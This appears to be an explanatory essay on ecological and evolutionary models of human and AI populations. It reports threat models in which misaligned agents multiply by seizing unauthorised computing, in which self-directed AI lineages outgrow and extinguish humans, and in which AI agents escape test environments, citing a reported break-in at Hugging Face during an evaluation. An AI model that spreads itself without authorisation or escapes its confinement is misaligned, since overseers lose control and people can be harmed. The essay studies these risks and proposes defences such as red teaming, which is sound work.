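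In this example, only one of the two benefits saturates, which is enough to limit growth. *Ecological theory of mutualism* (Hale and Valdovinos, 2021) reviewed about ninety years of two-species models and found that saturation, whatever its cause, leads to stable coexistence at high numbers. This is reassuring about the kind of outcome to expect, but gives little indication of how large the populations would be. In García-Algarra and colleagues' own model, a population with very strong mutual benefits approaches a maximum of 1/c, where c is a number the modeller chooses. A model of this type can show that human and AI populations would stop growing, but someone would have to measure the limit to know at what size.

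A species can also help another at some population sizes and harm it at others. In *Dynamics of Two Species with Density-Dependent Interactions and Application to Mutualism*, Mian, Billiard and colleagues (2025) give the example of plants that feed ants in return for protection. Too few ants offer too little protection, while too many eat more food than their protection is worth. The model therefore lets the sign of each species' effect on the other depend on both population sizes. Mian and colleagues show that the two populations can then cycle indefinitely, but that no cycle can arise around an equilibrium in a region where each species always helps the other.

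For AI, suppose (again with invented numbers) that A systems change the human capacity of 10 by 0.3A − 0.005A². Thirty AI systems raise the number of humans to 14.5. Each additional system lowers that number, but it stays above the level without AI until there are 60 systems. Above about 84, humans die out. A researcher who collected data only up to 30 systems would see only benefits.

### When AI needs people

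The two effects can also have opposite signs. Butler thought machines would treat people kindly because they needed them, and the equations can represent a version of this in which humans help AI while AI competes with humans. With a capacity of 10 for humans and 40 for AI, a harm to humans of 0.2 and a benefit to AI of 1, humans settle at about 1.7 and AI at about 41.7. The human population is lower than the 2.5 reached under plain competition because humans' help increases the number of AI systems competing with them. If the AI capacity is 60, humans still die out, since AI can sustain 60 systems without them.

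The outcome is different if AI cannot exist without people. If AI has no capacity of its own and every human supports four AI systems, A settles at 4H. The number of humans is then 10/(1 + 4a), which is about 5.6 when a is 0.2. It stays above zero however harmful each AI system is, because any fall in human numbers also reduces the number of AI systems, which relieves the pressure on humans.

In this model, being useful to AI does not protect humans unless they are indispensable. The protection continues after AI can survive alone, until the capacity that AI has without human help passes 50, the same threshold as under competition.

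### When a population is too small to survive

If humans also came to depend completely on AI, neither population could survive alone. Hale and Valdovinos report what happens in such cases if benefits do not saturate. With weak benefits, both populations always die out. With strong benefits, they die out if they start below a threshold and grow without limit if they start above it. (The original article had weak and strong the wrong way round in one caption, which *Correction to Ecological theory of mutualism* (2024) fixed.)

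Saturation replaces endless growth with a stable upper size, but there can still be a threshold below which populations die out. For example, two identical populations in García-Algarra and colleagues' model might each shrink at a rate of 2 when alone. They die out if both start at 5 but grow to about 117 if both start at 6. The rate of 2 was chosen for illustration, and the other parameter values come from one of the paper's diagrams.

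In that example, each population fails because its partner is too small, but a population can also fail because it is too small itself. In 1932 the ecologists Allee and Bowen found that goldfish in a group survived longer than a goldfish alone. Ecologists now speak of an Allee effect when a small population's growth per individual rises with its size. *Critical patch size generated by Allee effect in gypsy moth, Lymantria dispar* lists several causes, including failure to find a mate, weaker defence against predators and less efficient foraging.

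Under a weak Allee effect, a small population grows slowly. Under a strong one, a population shrinks if it is below a critical size, which *Estimating Allee Dynamics before They Can Be Observed*, a study of polar bears, calls the Allee threshold. *How Hives Collapse* describes honey bee colonies that have both a lower and an upper equilibrium. A colony below the lower equilibrium dies out, and a colony above it grows until deaths match the number of new bees.

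This could change the outcome of the competition example, in which the human population settled at 2.5 when the AI capacity was 40. If a human society needed a population of at least 3 to keep its farms, hospitals and schools running, it would die out at that capacity, even though it survives under the simpler equations.

### A critical size for AI populations

Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, apply the strong Allee effect to AI. They ask when a population of misaligned agents, those that pursue goals their developers did not intend, would start to grow by itself. In their model, agents multiply by gaining unauthorised access to computing resources. Humans affect the agents only through the defences they put up and the resources they leave within reach, and are not modelled as a second population.

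Crawley and Tanaka count an AI system as a member of the population only if it is active and can help add more members. A controller and its subagents count as one member when they act as one system.

If every agent works alone, the population follows

τ dN/dt = N(κq − μ)

Each attempt to add agents takes an average time τ and succeeds with probability q. A success adds κ new agents on average. In that time, the population loses a fraction μ of its members, for instance because someone shuts them down or their computing budget runs out. The population grows if q is greater than μ/κ. With κ = 0.5 and μ = 0.1, agents need a success rate above 20 per cent at any population size. There is no critical size because doubling the population doubles both gains and losses.

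Collaboration changes this. All N agents now work on one shared attempt, which adds κN agents if it succeeds, and its probability of success, p(N), rises with the size of the group:

p(N) = 1 − (1 − p_ref)(N/N_ref)^(−β)

Here p_ref is the success rate of a tested group of N_ref agents, and β measures how much collaboration helps. Crawley and Tanaka derive this curve by treating an attempt as a search through many possible courses of action. They assume that the work needed to search rises exponentially with depth, that each small increase in depth resolves the same fraction of the remaining failures, and that a group's useful work is proportional to its size. With β = 0.035, doubling the group eliminates only about 2.4 per cent of the remaining failures.

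Even so small a gain can be enough. The population breaks even when p(N) equals μ/κ, which happens at

N_crit = N_ref((1 − p_ref)/(1 − μ/κ))^(1/β)

In Crawley and Tanaka's example, the largest group tested has 16 agents and succeeds 10 per cent of the time. Breaking even requires 20 per cent, so a laboratory would see that this group cannot sustain itself. But a group larger than the critical size of about 463 would grow, even though its individual agents were no more capable.

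The number 463 itself is fragile. The exponent 1/β is about 29, so a small change in any input has a large effect on the result. Changing one input at a time in their formula gives:

| Change to the example | Critical size |
|---|---|
| None | 463 |
| The group of 16 succeeds 12 per cent of the time, not 10 | about 240 |
| Breaking even requires 30 per cent, not 20 | about 21,000 |
| β is 0.069 | about 88 |
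| β is 0.025 | about 1,780 |

The two values of β are the highest and lowest that Crawley and Tanaka obtained by fitting their curve to OpenAI's results on a software security benchmark at five levels of reasoning effort. Each fit uses three group sizes (1, 4 and 16). Crawley and Tanaka call the fits a consistency check and warn that many other curves would go through the same points. The benchmark also doesn't test whether agents can add to their own numbers. More encouragingly, the third row suggests that defenders could raise the threshold enormously by finding and shutting down agents somewhat faster.

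The critical size also depends on the form of collaboration. Crawley and Tanaka consider a group whose useful work levels off because of a bottleneck, such as a shared communication channel. With the scale they choose, the critical size rises to about 550, and if β is below about 0.026, no group can grow. If members of larger groups get in each other's way, only populations between about 761 and 2,610 grow, and larger ones shrink.

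The model's results depend heavily on two further premises. The first is that a success adds agents in proportion to the size of the group. If a success instead added at most 10 agents however large the group was, and a tenth of the agents disappeared during each attempt, losses would outweigh gains in any population above 100. The second is that resources never run out, so a population above the critical size grows without limit, whereas a bee colony stops growing at an upper equilibrium. Crawley and Tanaka acknowledge this and suggest letting κ depend on N when resources become scarce.

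Their equation also follows the average over many possible histories, which can differ greatly from a typical history when the whole group shares each success or failure. With κ = 0.5 and μ = 0.1, a success multiplies the population by 1.4 and a failure by 0.9. At the critical size, one attempt in five succeeds, so a typical run of five attempts shrinks the population to about 0.92 of its starting size (1.4 × 0.9⁴). The average stays level only because a few lucky populations grow a great deal. For a typical population to grow, the success rate would have to be about 24 per cent and the group about 1,900. The gap between average and typical outcomes is smaller if each attempt changes the population by less.

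### Population pacing and ecological red teaming

Crawley and Tanaka draw two proposals from the model. One is ecological red teaming. Red teaming means probing a system for dangerous behaviour before someone else finds it. Existing tests of groups of agents usually keep the number of agents fixed, while ecological red teaming would examine whether the population could grow. Testers would measure how the success rate changes with group size, how many agents the acquired resources could support, and how quickly defenders remove unauthorised agents.

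Population pacing means increasing the number of agents gradually in controlled environments while measuring how their capability changes. A developer would estimate the critical size and keep deployments below it. The developer would repeat the estimate for every new generation of models, because the critical size is smaller for more capable agents.

The case for testing larger groups doesn't depend on the exact formula. OpenAI used about 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem, while Crawley and Tanaka found published multi-agent results on cyber tasks only for groups of up to 16. If capability rises with group size at all, results for 16 agents are weak evidence about 10,000. The table shows that the formula cannot predict results for 10,000 agents from results for 16, so measuring success rates at group sizes close to those in actual use seems more valuable than calculating a critical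 size from small groups.

The tests also carry the risk that agents will escape the test environment. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, did so during a cyber evaluation. A test with thousands of agents is useful only if its environment can confine them.

### How far the comparison with animals holds

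*A Study of AI Population Dynamics with Million-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2017) describes an early simulation with 10,000 predators and 5,000 prey on a grid, in which the predators learned to hunt by trial and error. The two populations rose and fell in cycles like those of the Lotka–Volterra equations, which model animal predators and prey. When Yang and colleagues switched off the trained predators' learning and moved them to a world where prey bred faster, the cycles vanished, the prey multiplied and the predators starved.

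The result is less surprising than it may sound, because Yang and colleagues had programmed the prey to breed at a fixed rate and the predators to starve without food, which are two of the main premises of the Lotka–Volterra equations. The third, that predators can catch prey, came from learning. The run with two million agents tested only whether predators hunt in groups, and kept the number of predators fixed. The simulation contains no humans, and its agents breed because they are programmed to.

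At present, companies mostly decide how many AI systems to run, whereas the term r_A A assumes that a larger AI population produces new systems faster. A company can start 10,000 agents in a day or switch them all off, however many are already running. If companies run AI only while human customers pay for it, the number of AI systems follows the number of people, as in the example with four systems per person. If AI systems could earn enough from one another to cover their costs, AI would have a capacity of its own, and humans would no longer be protected by AI's dependence on them.

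The interaction terms have a similar problem. Hosni and Vulpiani describe how Volterra reasoned by analogy with the physics of gases, treating big fish and small fish like atoms that collide at random. People and AI systems affect each other through prices, laws and deliberate choices, and there is no reason to expect these to work like collisions. *Evolution equations with applications to population dynamics* (2021) instead lets one population choose how aggressively to attack the other. With the right strategy, it can eliminate its rival in a finite time, whereas under the ordinary competition equations a losing population shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it.

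Capacities also change. Farming raised the number of people the Earth can feed, and every new power station or chip factory makes room for more AI. In the competition example, humans die out if the AI capacity is more than five times their own. If the AI capacity starts at 40 and grows by 10 per cent a year, and the human capacity starts at 10 and grows by 1 per cent, the ratio passes five in less than three years. Human numbers would then fall slowly, leaving people a long time to respond, for instance by limiting AI's use of land and energy.

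The equations treat a fall to zero as permanent for both populations. This is true of humans but not of AI, because a company can restart an AI system from a stored file years after the last copy stopped running. A new version of an AI system can also change the behaviour of every copy at once, so the effects a and b can shift suddenly. Lo and Zhao let the behaviour of AI lineages evolve under selection, so AI's effect on humans is a result of their model instead of a number the modeller chooses.

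## When selection favours AI that helps people, and when both survive

If AI behaviour evolves, it could easily evolve away from helping people. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argued that the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish, because even if some developers build altruistic systems, others will build less altruistic ones that outcompete them.

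Hendrycks begins with the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: the members of a population must differ, later members must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. These conditions don't require genes, and Hendrycks gives the example of web browsers. Internet Explorer lost its users, and Microsoft built its next browser on the same technology as Chrome. Like Lo and Zhao, he thinks AI systems meet the conditions too.

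The argument that selection produces selfish AI depends on competition. Suppose one company tells its AI agents never to break the law, and another tells its agents not to get caught breaking it. The second company's agents have more options, so they will generally do better, and rivals will copy them.

Hendrycks calls an AI system's behaviour selfish if it helps the system spread at the expense of others, whatever the system intends. This definition is very wide. By his account, an AI system that automates a task and leaves someone jobless has often behaved selfishly. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which repeats the argument, adds the example of AI systems that help people develop more intelligent but less interpretable successors. In both cases the system may have done exactly what its customer wanted. Selfish AI in this sense is more likely than AI that disobeys its owners,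 and evidence of such selfishness is not evidence that AI will disobey.

Selection has also produced plenty of cooperation in nature, but Hendrycks doubts that the same mechanisms would protect humans. Kin selection favours helping relatives, and AI systems are not related to humans. Group selection favours groups that work well together, but a group of AI systems would not benefit from human members who contributed nothing. Reciprocity, the exchange of favours, could work for a while, but Hendrycks expects it to end once AI systems are far more capable than people, because people would then have little to offer.

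In a November 2026 preprint, Lo and Zhao model reciprocity to work out the amount of help that selection would favour, what could end that help, and whether it would be enough to keep humans alive.

### The premises

The model divides time into AI generations, each lasting one cycle of training and deployment, which takes between three months and a year. In each generation, every AI instance is either aligned or self-directed. An aligned instance uses a fraction c of its resources to provide a service to humans, such as public health or infrastructure maintenance, while a self-directed instance uses all of its resources to produce more instances. Each lineage has a heritable aligned share, f, the fraction of its instances that are aligned.

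Most cycles are normal. In a normal cycle, a self-directed instance leaves m instances for the next cycle, and an aligned one leaves m(1 − c). But with probability p, a failure hits every instance at once. The cause could be a fault in shared model weights, a break in the energy supply or a coordinated shutdown.

After a failure, instances continue only if someone or something restores them. Humans restore an aligned instance with probability s, the targeting accuracy, and a self-directed one with probability 1 − s. At s = 1 humans restore only instances that helped them, and at s = 0.5 they ignore behaviour altogether. Each instance that humans restore leaves h_H instances. The lineage's own autonomous restoration adds h_A for every instance, whether or not it helped. The average numbers left for the next cycle are:

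| | After a failure | After a normal cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned instance | s·h_H + h_A | m(1 − c) |
| Self-directed instance | (1 − s)h_H + h_A | m |

A lineage's aligned share stays the same, so selection works only through some lineages outgrowing others.

### Why benefits to everyone do not favour helping

Suppose AI systems make humans richer, and humans spend some of the money on data centres that raise the growth of every lineage by 5 per cent per cycle. Suppose also that helping humans reduces a fully aligned lineage's growth by 10 per cent. If a lineage would otherwise multiply by m in a normal cycle, a fully aligned one now multiplies by 0.945m and a self-directed one by 1.05m. Because the data centres help both equally, the aligned lineage still shrinks by a tenth relative to the self-directed one each cycle. If the two start at equal size, the aligned lineage is about 12 per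 cent as large as the other after 20 cycles.

The same happens however large the shared benefit is. Lo and Zhao prove that the aligned share that selection favours is zero when s = 0.5, because helping then sets aligned instances back and gives them nothing that self-directed ones don't also get. Selection can eliminate every lineage that helps people even if AI depends on people completely, as Butler thought machines did.

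### Helping as insurance

Targeted restoration changes this because a failure hits a whole lineage at once. Suppose that humans target perfectly, AI cannot restore itself, helping costs 10 per cent, and one failure occurs in 50 cycles. A lineage that never helps disappears in the failure. One that always helps survives intact but loses a tenth of its growth in each of the other 49 cycles. The table compares the final sizes of lineages that start equal:

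| Aligned share | Size after 50 cycles, relative to the largest |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 82 per cent |
| 0.2 | 100 per cent |
| 0.5 | 54 per cent |
| 1 | 8 per cent |

The lineage that helps with a fifth of its instances loses the other four fifths in the failure. It still ends up about 13 times as large as the lineage that always helps, because it gave up only 2 per cent of its growth in normal cycles.

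Helping leaves an instance with fewer copies in ordinary cycles but allows it to be restored after a failure, much as fire insurance costs money every year and pays out only after a fire. The average can be misleading for the same reason as in Crawley and Tanaka's model. If m is 1.5, a restored instance counts as one, and failures strike one cycle in 50, a self-directed instance leaves 1.47 instances per cycle on average and an aligned one about 1.34. Despite its higher average, the self-directed lineage dies out at the first failure.

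Lo and Zhao borrow this reasoning from earlier work by Brennan and Lo on behaviour under shared risk. Growth compounds from one cycle to the next, so selection favours the lineage with the highest average logarithm of growth. A lineage that falls to zero in any cycle stays there, however much it grew before.

### The favoured aligned share

If humans help AI only after failures, the aligned share that selection favours is

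f* = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/r − (1 − p)(h_A/h_H)/r

where r = 2s − 1 is the difference between an aligned and a self-directed instance's chances of human restoration. The formula holds for s above 0.5, and a result below 0 counts as 0 and one above 1 as 1.

The first term, which Lo and Zhao call the hedge, is the value of helping as insurance. It rises as failures become more frequent and falls as helping becomes more burdensome. The second term, leakage, comes from human help that reaches self-directed instances by mistake. The third, substitution, comes from the lineage's ability to restore itself, which gives it protection it would otherwise have to earn.

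With a failure probability of 0.02 and a helping cost of 0.10, the formula gives:

| Targeting accuracy | Autonomous restoration, relative to human | Hedge | Leakage | Substitution | Aligned share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.054 | 0 | 0.146 |
| 0.95 | 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.054 | 0.109 | 0.037 |
| 0.85 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0 | 0 |

The share cannot exceed 0.20, because the other two terms only subtract. Selection favours any helping only if targeting accuracy exceeds about 0.855, even when AI cannot restore itself at all. At an accuracy of 0.85, a lineage that never helps still gets 15 per cent of its instances back, which is most of the protection it would have gained by helping under perfect targeting.

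The limit on autonomous restoration is similarly low. At a targeting accuracy of 0.95, helping disappears for lack of incentive once AI's capacity to repair AI systems reaches about 13 per cent of human capacity. With perfect targeting, the limit is about 20 per cent.

Because of the hedge term, AI that rarely fails gains little from helping people in this model. If engineers made AI infrastructure more reliable and halved the failure probability to 0.01, the maximum share would fall to 0.10 and the minimum accuracy would rise to about 0.916.

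### Regular rewards do more than rescue

Humans can also reward helpful AI in normal cycles, for instance with money, hardware or data. Suppose a rewarded instance receives an extra fraction B of its normal yield, and humans choose which instances to reward as accurately as before. In Lo and Zhao's general formula, the hedge term then becomes p(1 + (1 − s)B)/(c − rB).

With an accuracy of 0.95 and no autonomous restoration, a 5 per cent reward raises the aligned share from 0.146 to about 0.31, and a 9 per cent reward raises it to 1.

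Once rB is at least c, which here means a reward of about 11 per cent, AI gets back at least as much as it gives up by helping in every normal cycle. Selection then favours full alignment even if failures are very rare or AI can restore itself perfectly. Lo and Zhao compare this condition to Hamilton's rule in biology, under which helping relatives spreads if relatedness times benefit exceeds cost. Targeting accuracy, through r, takes the place of relatedness.

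This result matters more for policy than the insurance mechanism does. Rescue after a failure can support only a modest amount of helping unless failures are frequent or helping takes few resources, while a modest regular reward can support full alignment. But the reward has to go mostly to AI that helps people in general. In the model, a customer who pays for an AI system that serves the customer and harms everyone else is rewarding self-direction.

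### Investment in autonomy

Autonomous restoration has been fixed so far. Lo and Zhao next let a lineage use part of its yield for its own recovery, and they compare the return with that from helping people. Each unit of yield used for helping brings r·h_H/c units of extra human restoration, which is 9 units when accuracy is 0.95, cost is 0.10 and h_H = 1.

If a unit of investment produces less than 9 units of autonomous restoration, selection favours lineages that help humans and don't invest. Above 9, it favours lineages that invest and never help. Near the threshold, the favoured lineage gives up about 1.5 per cent of its yield in both cases, but the use of that yield switches abruptly from helping humans to benefiting the lineage itself as the return on investment rises past 9.

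The gradual decline in the formula can therefore give a false sense of security. The formula describes cases where a lineage gains autonomy without investing in it, such as by using a backup system that someone else built. Where autonomy requires investment, the aligned share does not decline until better technology makes the investment worthwhile, and then it falls to zero.

Humans can raise the threshold by targeting more accurately, restoring more of what they target, or reducing how much an AI gives up to help. If it gave up 5 per cent instead of 10, investment would have to be twice as productive to replace helping.

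### More AI systems sharing the same human help

Helping can disappear as the number of AI instances grows, even if AI technology stays the same. Suppose humans can restore a million instances after a failure, and AI can restore 1 per cent of its instances alone. With a million instances, AI can restore 10,000 alone, a hundredth of the number humans can restore. With 10 million, AI can restore 100,000 alone, a tenth of the number humans can restore, because human capacity is now spread over ten times as many instances.

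At an accuracy of 0.95 and the earlier values for failures and costs, the aligned share falls as the AI population grows:

| AI instances | Favoured aligned share |
|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.135 |
| 5 million | 0.091 |
| 10 million | 0.037 |
| 13.4 million or more | 0 |

If AI can keep growing without humans, its numbers eventually stay above the limit and helping ends for good. If it can't, repeated failures bring its numbers back down, and helping may return for a time.

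The dilution result assumes that humans have to restore instances one by one, but one software patch can repair a million copies as easily as ten. A larger AI population would therefore reduce the incentive to help when failures destroy chips or use up electricity, but not when a patch can fix them.

### Free riding among humans

Targeting takes effort because someone has to find out what an AI system did before deciding whether to restore it. Lo and Zhao divide humans into those who make this effort and those who restore AI systems at random. With the same failure probability and helping cost, and no autonomous restoration, about 71 per cent of people have to make the effort before selection favours any helping, assuming their judgements are always right. If they are right 95 per cent of the time, the threshold rises to about 79 per cent.

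If everyone benefits from helpful AI, including people who never check anything, then checking puts careful humans at a disadvantage. They have fewer descendants, so selection eliminates them, and AI then loses its incentive to help.

The result changes if careful people keep part of the benefit for themselves. Above a critical fraction of careful people, carefulness spreads, because more of it leads to more helpful AI and a larger private benefit. Below that fraction it dies out. The critical fraction falls as AI gains more influence over human lives, so carefulness that is too rare to spread today could spread later, if enough of it survives until then.

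This process is too slow to worry about if it is taken literally as human evolution. Suppose that 90 per cent of people are careful and always right, and that being careful leaves them with about 5 per cent fewer descendants per generation. The careful fraction would take about 26 generations, or 650 years, to fall to 71 per cent. People can copy a neighbour's habits or change a law much faster.

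Free riding is still a problem on shorter timescales. A company that pays for a thorough evaluation may lose business to one that doesn't, while both benefit if AI systems in general become safer. But a government can tax everyone to pay for evaluation, which removes the advantage of not paying. Lo and Zhao acknowledge that institutions and collective decisions could change their result.

### How much helping humans need

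Selection can favour some helping and still leave humans worse off every generation. To find out when it does, Lo and Zhao add an equation for human growth per human generation:

human growth rate = γ + Λ(fβ₊ − (1 − f)β₋)

Here γ is the rate at which the human population would grow without AI, β₊ is the benefit of aligned activity, and β₋ is the harm from self-directed activity. Exposure, Λ, is AI's influence on human life, and it increases with the number of AI instances per human.

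As AI becomes very numerous, exposure approaches a maximum, Λ_max. Human growth at that point is zero if the aligned share equals

f_req = (β₋ − γ/Λ_max)/(β₊ + β₋)

This is the required aligned share. For example, with invented values of 0.1 for γ, 0.8 for β₊, 0.2 for β₋ and 1 for the maximum exposure, the required share is 0.10. At an aligned share of 0.146, the human population grows by at least 4.7 per cent per generation. At a share of 0.037, it eventually shrinks by about 6 per cent per generation, even though selection still favours some helping.

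Survival therefore requires stricter conditions than helping does. For a failure probability of 0.02 and a helping cost of 0.10, the limits are:

| | For any helping | For an aligned share above 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| Targeting accuracy, with no autonomous restoration | above 0.855 | above 0.915 |
| Autonomous restoration relative to human, at an accuracy of 0.95 | below 0.134 | below 0.042 |

An AI system that restores itself a tenth as well as humans can falls between the two limits in the second row. Anyone who looked only for helpful behaviour would find some and could wrongly conclude that humans were safe.

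The aligned share that humans need depends on how much good an aligned instance does compared with the harm a self-directed one does. If exposure can grow without limit, the required share is f_req = β₋/(β₊ + β₋), which is one half when the good and the harm are equal. With an aligned share of 0.146, each aligned instance has to do almost six times as much good as a self-directed one does harm.

Lo and Zhao prove that humans go extinct if the aligned share is below the requirement and AI can outgrow humans without their help. If the share is above the requirement, both populations grow forever.

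### Identical starts, opposite outcomes

Human help also depends on how many humans there are, so Lo and Zhao ran simulations in which the human capacity to restore AI rises and falls with the human population. A growing human population makes helping more valuable to AI lineages, and more helping makes the human population grow. A shrinking population has the opposite effect.

They set the failure probability at 0.10, the helping cost at 0.20, the targeting accuracy at 0.98 and autonomous restoration at 0.5. The required aligned share was 0.32. By their formula, the favoured share passes 0.32 only if the human population exceeds about 2.9 (in the model's units), and a population below about 0.97 gets no help.

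At first, AI is too scarce to do humans much harm, so the human population grows even though the aligned share is below the required 0.32. If humans become numerous enough before AI does, the share passes 0.32 and the human population keeps growing. Otherwise, human numbers start to fall, which reduces the incentive to help humans, and the population declines towards zero.

Two runs with identical parameters and starting populations ended in opposite ways. In one, AI failed five times during the first human generation, which gave humans time, and the aligned share passed the requirement in the fourth generation. In the other, AI failed only once in the first generation and grew faster, and humans lost the race.

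Humans won within ten human generations in 52 per cent of 1,000 simulations that started the same way but had different random sequences of failures. This shows how much luck can matter when the two sides are closely matched, but it isn't an estimate of humans' real chances, because Lo and Zhao chose the starting populations and every parameter.

The simulations also treat human help as a patch that serves any number of instances. Lo and Zhao prove that if humans instead have a fixed total capacity to divide among all instances, humans are certain to die out whenever AI can outgrow them without their help and the required share is above zero.

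### When AI cannot restore itself

If AI has no autonomous restoration, however, the substitution term is zero, so the size of the human population has no effect on the favoured aligned share. With a targeting accuracy of 0.80 and the other values from the simulations, the share stays at 0.20, below the required 0.32.

Humans still survive because AI cannot do without them, as in the population models. As AI becomes more numerous, the human population falls and can restore fewer AI instances. Each failure then does more damage to AI until its population collapses. This allows humans to recover, and the cycle can begin again. Lo and Zhao prove that AI cannot drive the human population to zero in this case, provided that exposure has a maximum and human help falls to zero as the human population does.

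This protection has two weaknesses. First, a population can stay above zero and still become disastrously small. The model has no minimum size below which human society stops working, so a collapse from billions to thousands counts as survival if the population then recovers.

The second is that AI can grow without people even if it can restore only a tiny fraction of itself autonomously. If the AI population grows by 50 per cent in a normal cycle, 49 normal cycles multiply it by about 425 million. With one failure every 50 cycles, it can therefore keep growing in the long run if it restores just one instance in 400 million by itself (the model allows fractions of an instance). An AI population limited by chips and electricity would grow more slowly and need to restore more, but a little autonomy could still make it much less vulnerable than one that depends on humans completely.

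### What human growth leaves out

Lo and Zhao assume the human growth equation instead of deriving it from an economy. Their model has no production, wages or food supply to determine how much good an aligned instance does, and nobody has measured β₊ or β₋. All their results on human survival depend on this equation, while their results on the favoured aligned share depend on it only if human numbers affect restoration.

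The equation also measures benefit by population growth, so a medicine that saves children counts as a benefit but one that relieves pain in old age does not. Many rich countries have low birth rates, so AI could make people better off while their numbers fall. Population change in the model therefore doesn't necessarily show whether people are doing well or suffering.

The model has no carrying capacity either, so coexistence means that both populations grow without limit. Adding a carrying capacity could change who wins. In the coupled simulations, the human population must reach about 2.9 for the aligned share to reach the required level. If the Earth could support only 2.5, the share would never reach that level, however many failures slowed AI down.

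### Selection takes time

Most of the model's results assume that AI lineages already have the favoured aligned share, even when conditions change. Selection might take a long time to produce that share. With a failure probability of 0.02, a helping cost of 0.10 and an accuracy of 0.95, a lineage with the favoured share of 0.146 gains about 1.1 per cent per cycle on one that never helps. If it starts at a thousandth of its rival's size, it needs at least 600 cycles on average to catch up, or 300 years at two cycles a year.

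Lo and Zhao report similar delays. In simulations that started with mostly aligned instances, the median time to get close to the favoured share was between 600 and 2,200 AI generations, or 12 to 45 human generations. Yet their coupled simulations follow the race over ten human generations and let AI adjust at the start of each one. With realistic delays, AI's starting behaviour might decide the race before selection had much effect, so the 52 per cent figure could be quite different.

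How long 2,200 generations would take depends on the length of an AI generation. Hendrycks imagined that millions or billions of AI generations could pass in a human lifetime, which would make 2,200 almost instantaneous. Lo and Zhao assume between 25 and 120 per human generation, based on current training cycles. If AI systems begin to modify themselves without a full training cycle, the number could move closer to Hendrycks's estimate.

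### Copies that all behave alike

The insurance mechanism works only if the instances of a lineage choose independently. Lo and Zhao also examine the opposite extreme, in which every instance of a lineage takes the same action in each cycle.

A lineage like that helps with everything or with nothing, so it cannot keep just a fifth of its instances aligned as insurance. With a failure probability of 0.02 and a cost of 0.10, selection favours full alignment only if targeting accuracy exceeds about 0.994, even without autonomous restoration. At an accuracy of 0.95, where independent instances would have an aligned share of 0.146, selection favours no helping.

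Autonomy also becomes more damaging. Under perfect targeting, helping ends once AI's own restoration exceeds about 0.6 per cent of human capacity, compared with about 20 per cent for independent instances. The premise that instances are independent seems the most doubtful of those behind the favoured share. A model may behave differently across its customers' tasks, but its developer usually trains all the copies to follow one policy on matters such as whether to obey the law.

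This change affects regular rewards much less. If rB is at least c, an aligned instance does at least as well as a self-directed one in normal cycles and better after failures, so full alignment wins whether or not the instances act together.

### Companies do the selecting

Lo and Zhao's preprint is dated 18 November 2026. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026), a companion paper by Brennan, Lo and Zhao, already cites it, but is not an independent check because the two papers share two authors. The older dispute over Hendrycks's argument is also relevant to the preprint, because Hendrycks's argument and the preprint both treat AI development as natural selection.

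In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich (2024) reply to Hendrycks that evolution becomes less Darwinian as intelligent agents direct more of it. They compare AI development to domestication. Dog breeding also involves variation, inheritance and unequal reproduction, but breeders choose which dogs reproduce and can pick docile ones. Companies and customers could likewise prefer obedient AI, even in a ruthless market.

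This is a good objection to inferring selfishness from selection alone, since Lewontin's three conditions don't determine which traits spread. It is less reassuring about which traits people will select for. Breeders have also produced fighting dogs, and a company may want an AI system that obeys the company and is aggressive towards everyone else.

In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry still describes Darwinian selection as a proven way to produce selfish and aggressive creatures, in computers as well as in living things. He seems to disagree with Hendrycks mainly about how long humans will keep control of the selection.

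Bryson (2025), in *Engineering and Responsibility*, objects to all biological metaphors for engineered systems, because people have a different kind of responsibility for what they engineer than for what evolves. This objection affects how to read Lo and Zhao's parameters, but not their mathematics, which applies to anything that copies itself or gets copied at different rates. Companies largely decide targeting accuracy and autonomous restoration when they choose which systems to fund and which to equip with automatic recovery, even though both parameters sound like facts of nature.

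Lo and Zhao recognise that selection by the organisations that develop AI could strengthen or weaken alignment. After a failure in a data centre, the operator will probably restart every system that earns money, whether or not it benefits humanity. Their formula suggests that the insurance mechanism would then fail, because targeting accuracy would be close to 0.5. In normal times, the operator invests in whatever customers pay for, which is a regular reward. Full alignment could follow from an ordinary market if customers pay more for AI that benefits people in general, as the domestication argument suggests, but selection favours the behaviour that Hendrycks fears if they pay more for AI that cuts corners.

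## Beliefs and shared knowledge when people learn from AI

The selection models measure AI's effect on people by whether the human population grows. AI can also change what people know and believe, because they now ask it questions they would once have investigated themselves. AI, in turn, learned most of its answers from human writing. Researchers have simulated whether this feedback loop leaves a society better informed, whether it makes AI worse, and whether AI agents can use it to spread a belief.

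### Rogers' paradox

In 1988 the anthropologist Alan Rogers found that easy copying need not make a population more successful. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that farmers earn 1 if they plant the best crop and nothing otherwise, and that the best crop changes in 10 per cent of years. A farmer who runs a trial always finds the best crop, but keeps only 0.8 because the trial costs 0.2. A farmer who copies what a random neighbour planted last year pays nothing, but earns 1 only if the neighbour was right and the best crop hasn't changed since.

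If everyone else runs trials, the first copier is right 90 per cent of the time and earns 0.9 on average, so copying spreads. Copiers then increasingly copy other copiers, so their information gets older. Copying stops spreading when about 56 per cent of farmers do it, because a copier then earns 0.8, the same as a farmer who runs a trial. The average income is therefore 0.8, the same as before anyone copied. Only 89 per cent of farmers now plant the best crop, but the savings on trials make up for the lost harvests.

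A trial earns 0.8 no matter how many farmers copy, and farmers switch to copying until it earns no more than a trial does, so the gain disappears. The same would happen with other numbers.

### An AI that learns from everyone

*Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction* (Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky, 2025) adds an AI system to a simulation of this kind. The simulation has 1,000 agents, and the best behaviour has a 1 per cent chance of changing at each step. Agents who learn for themselves succeed about 63 per cent of the time, after allowing for a penalty for learning this way. Agents with the best behaviour have a 93 per cent chance of surviving each step, and the others have an 85 per cent chance. New agents replace those that die and inherit their learning habits from survivors, apart from occasional mutations, so habits that keep agents alive spread.

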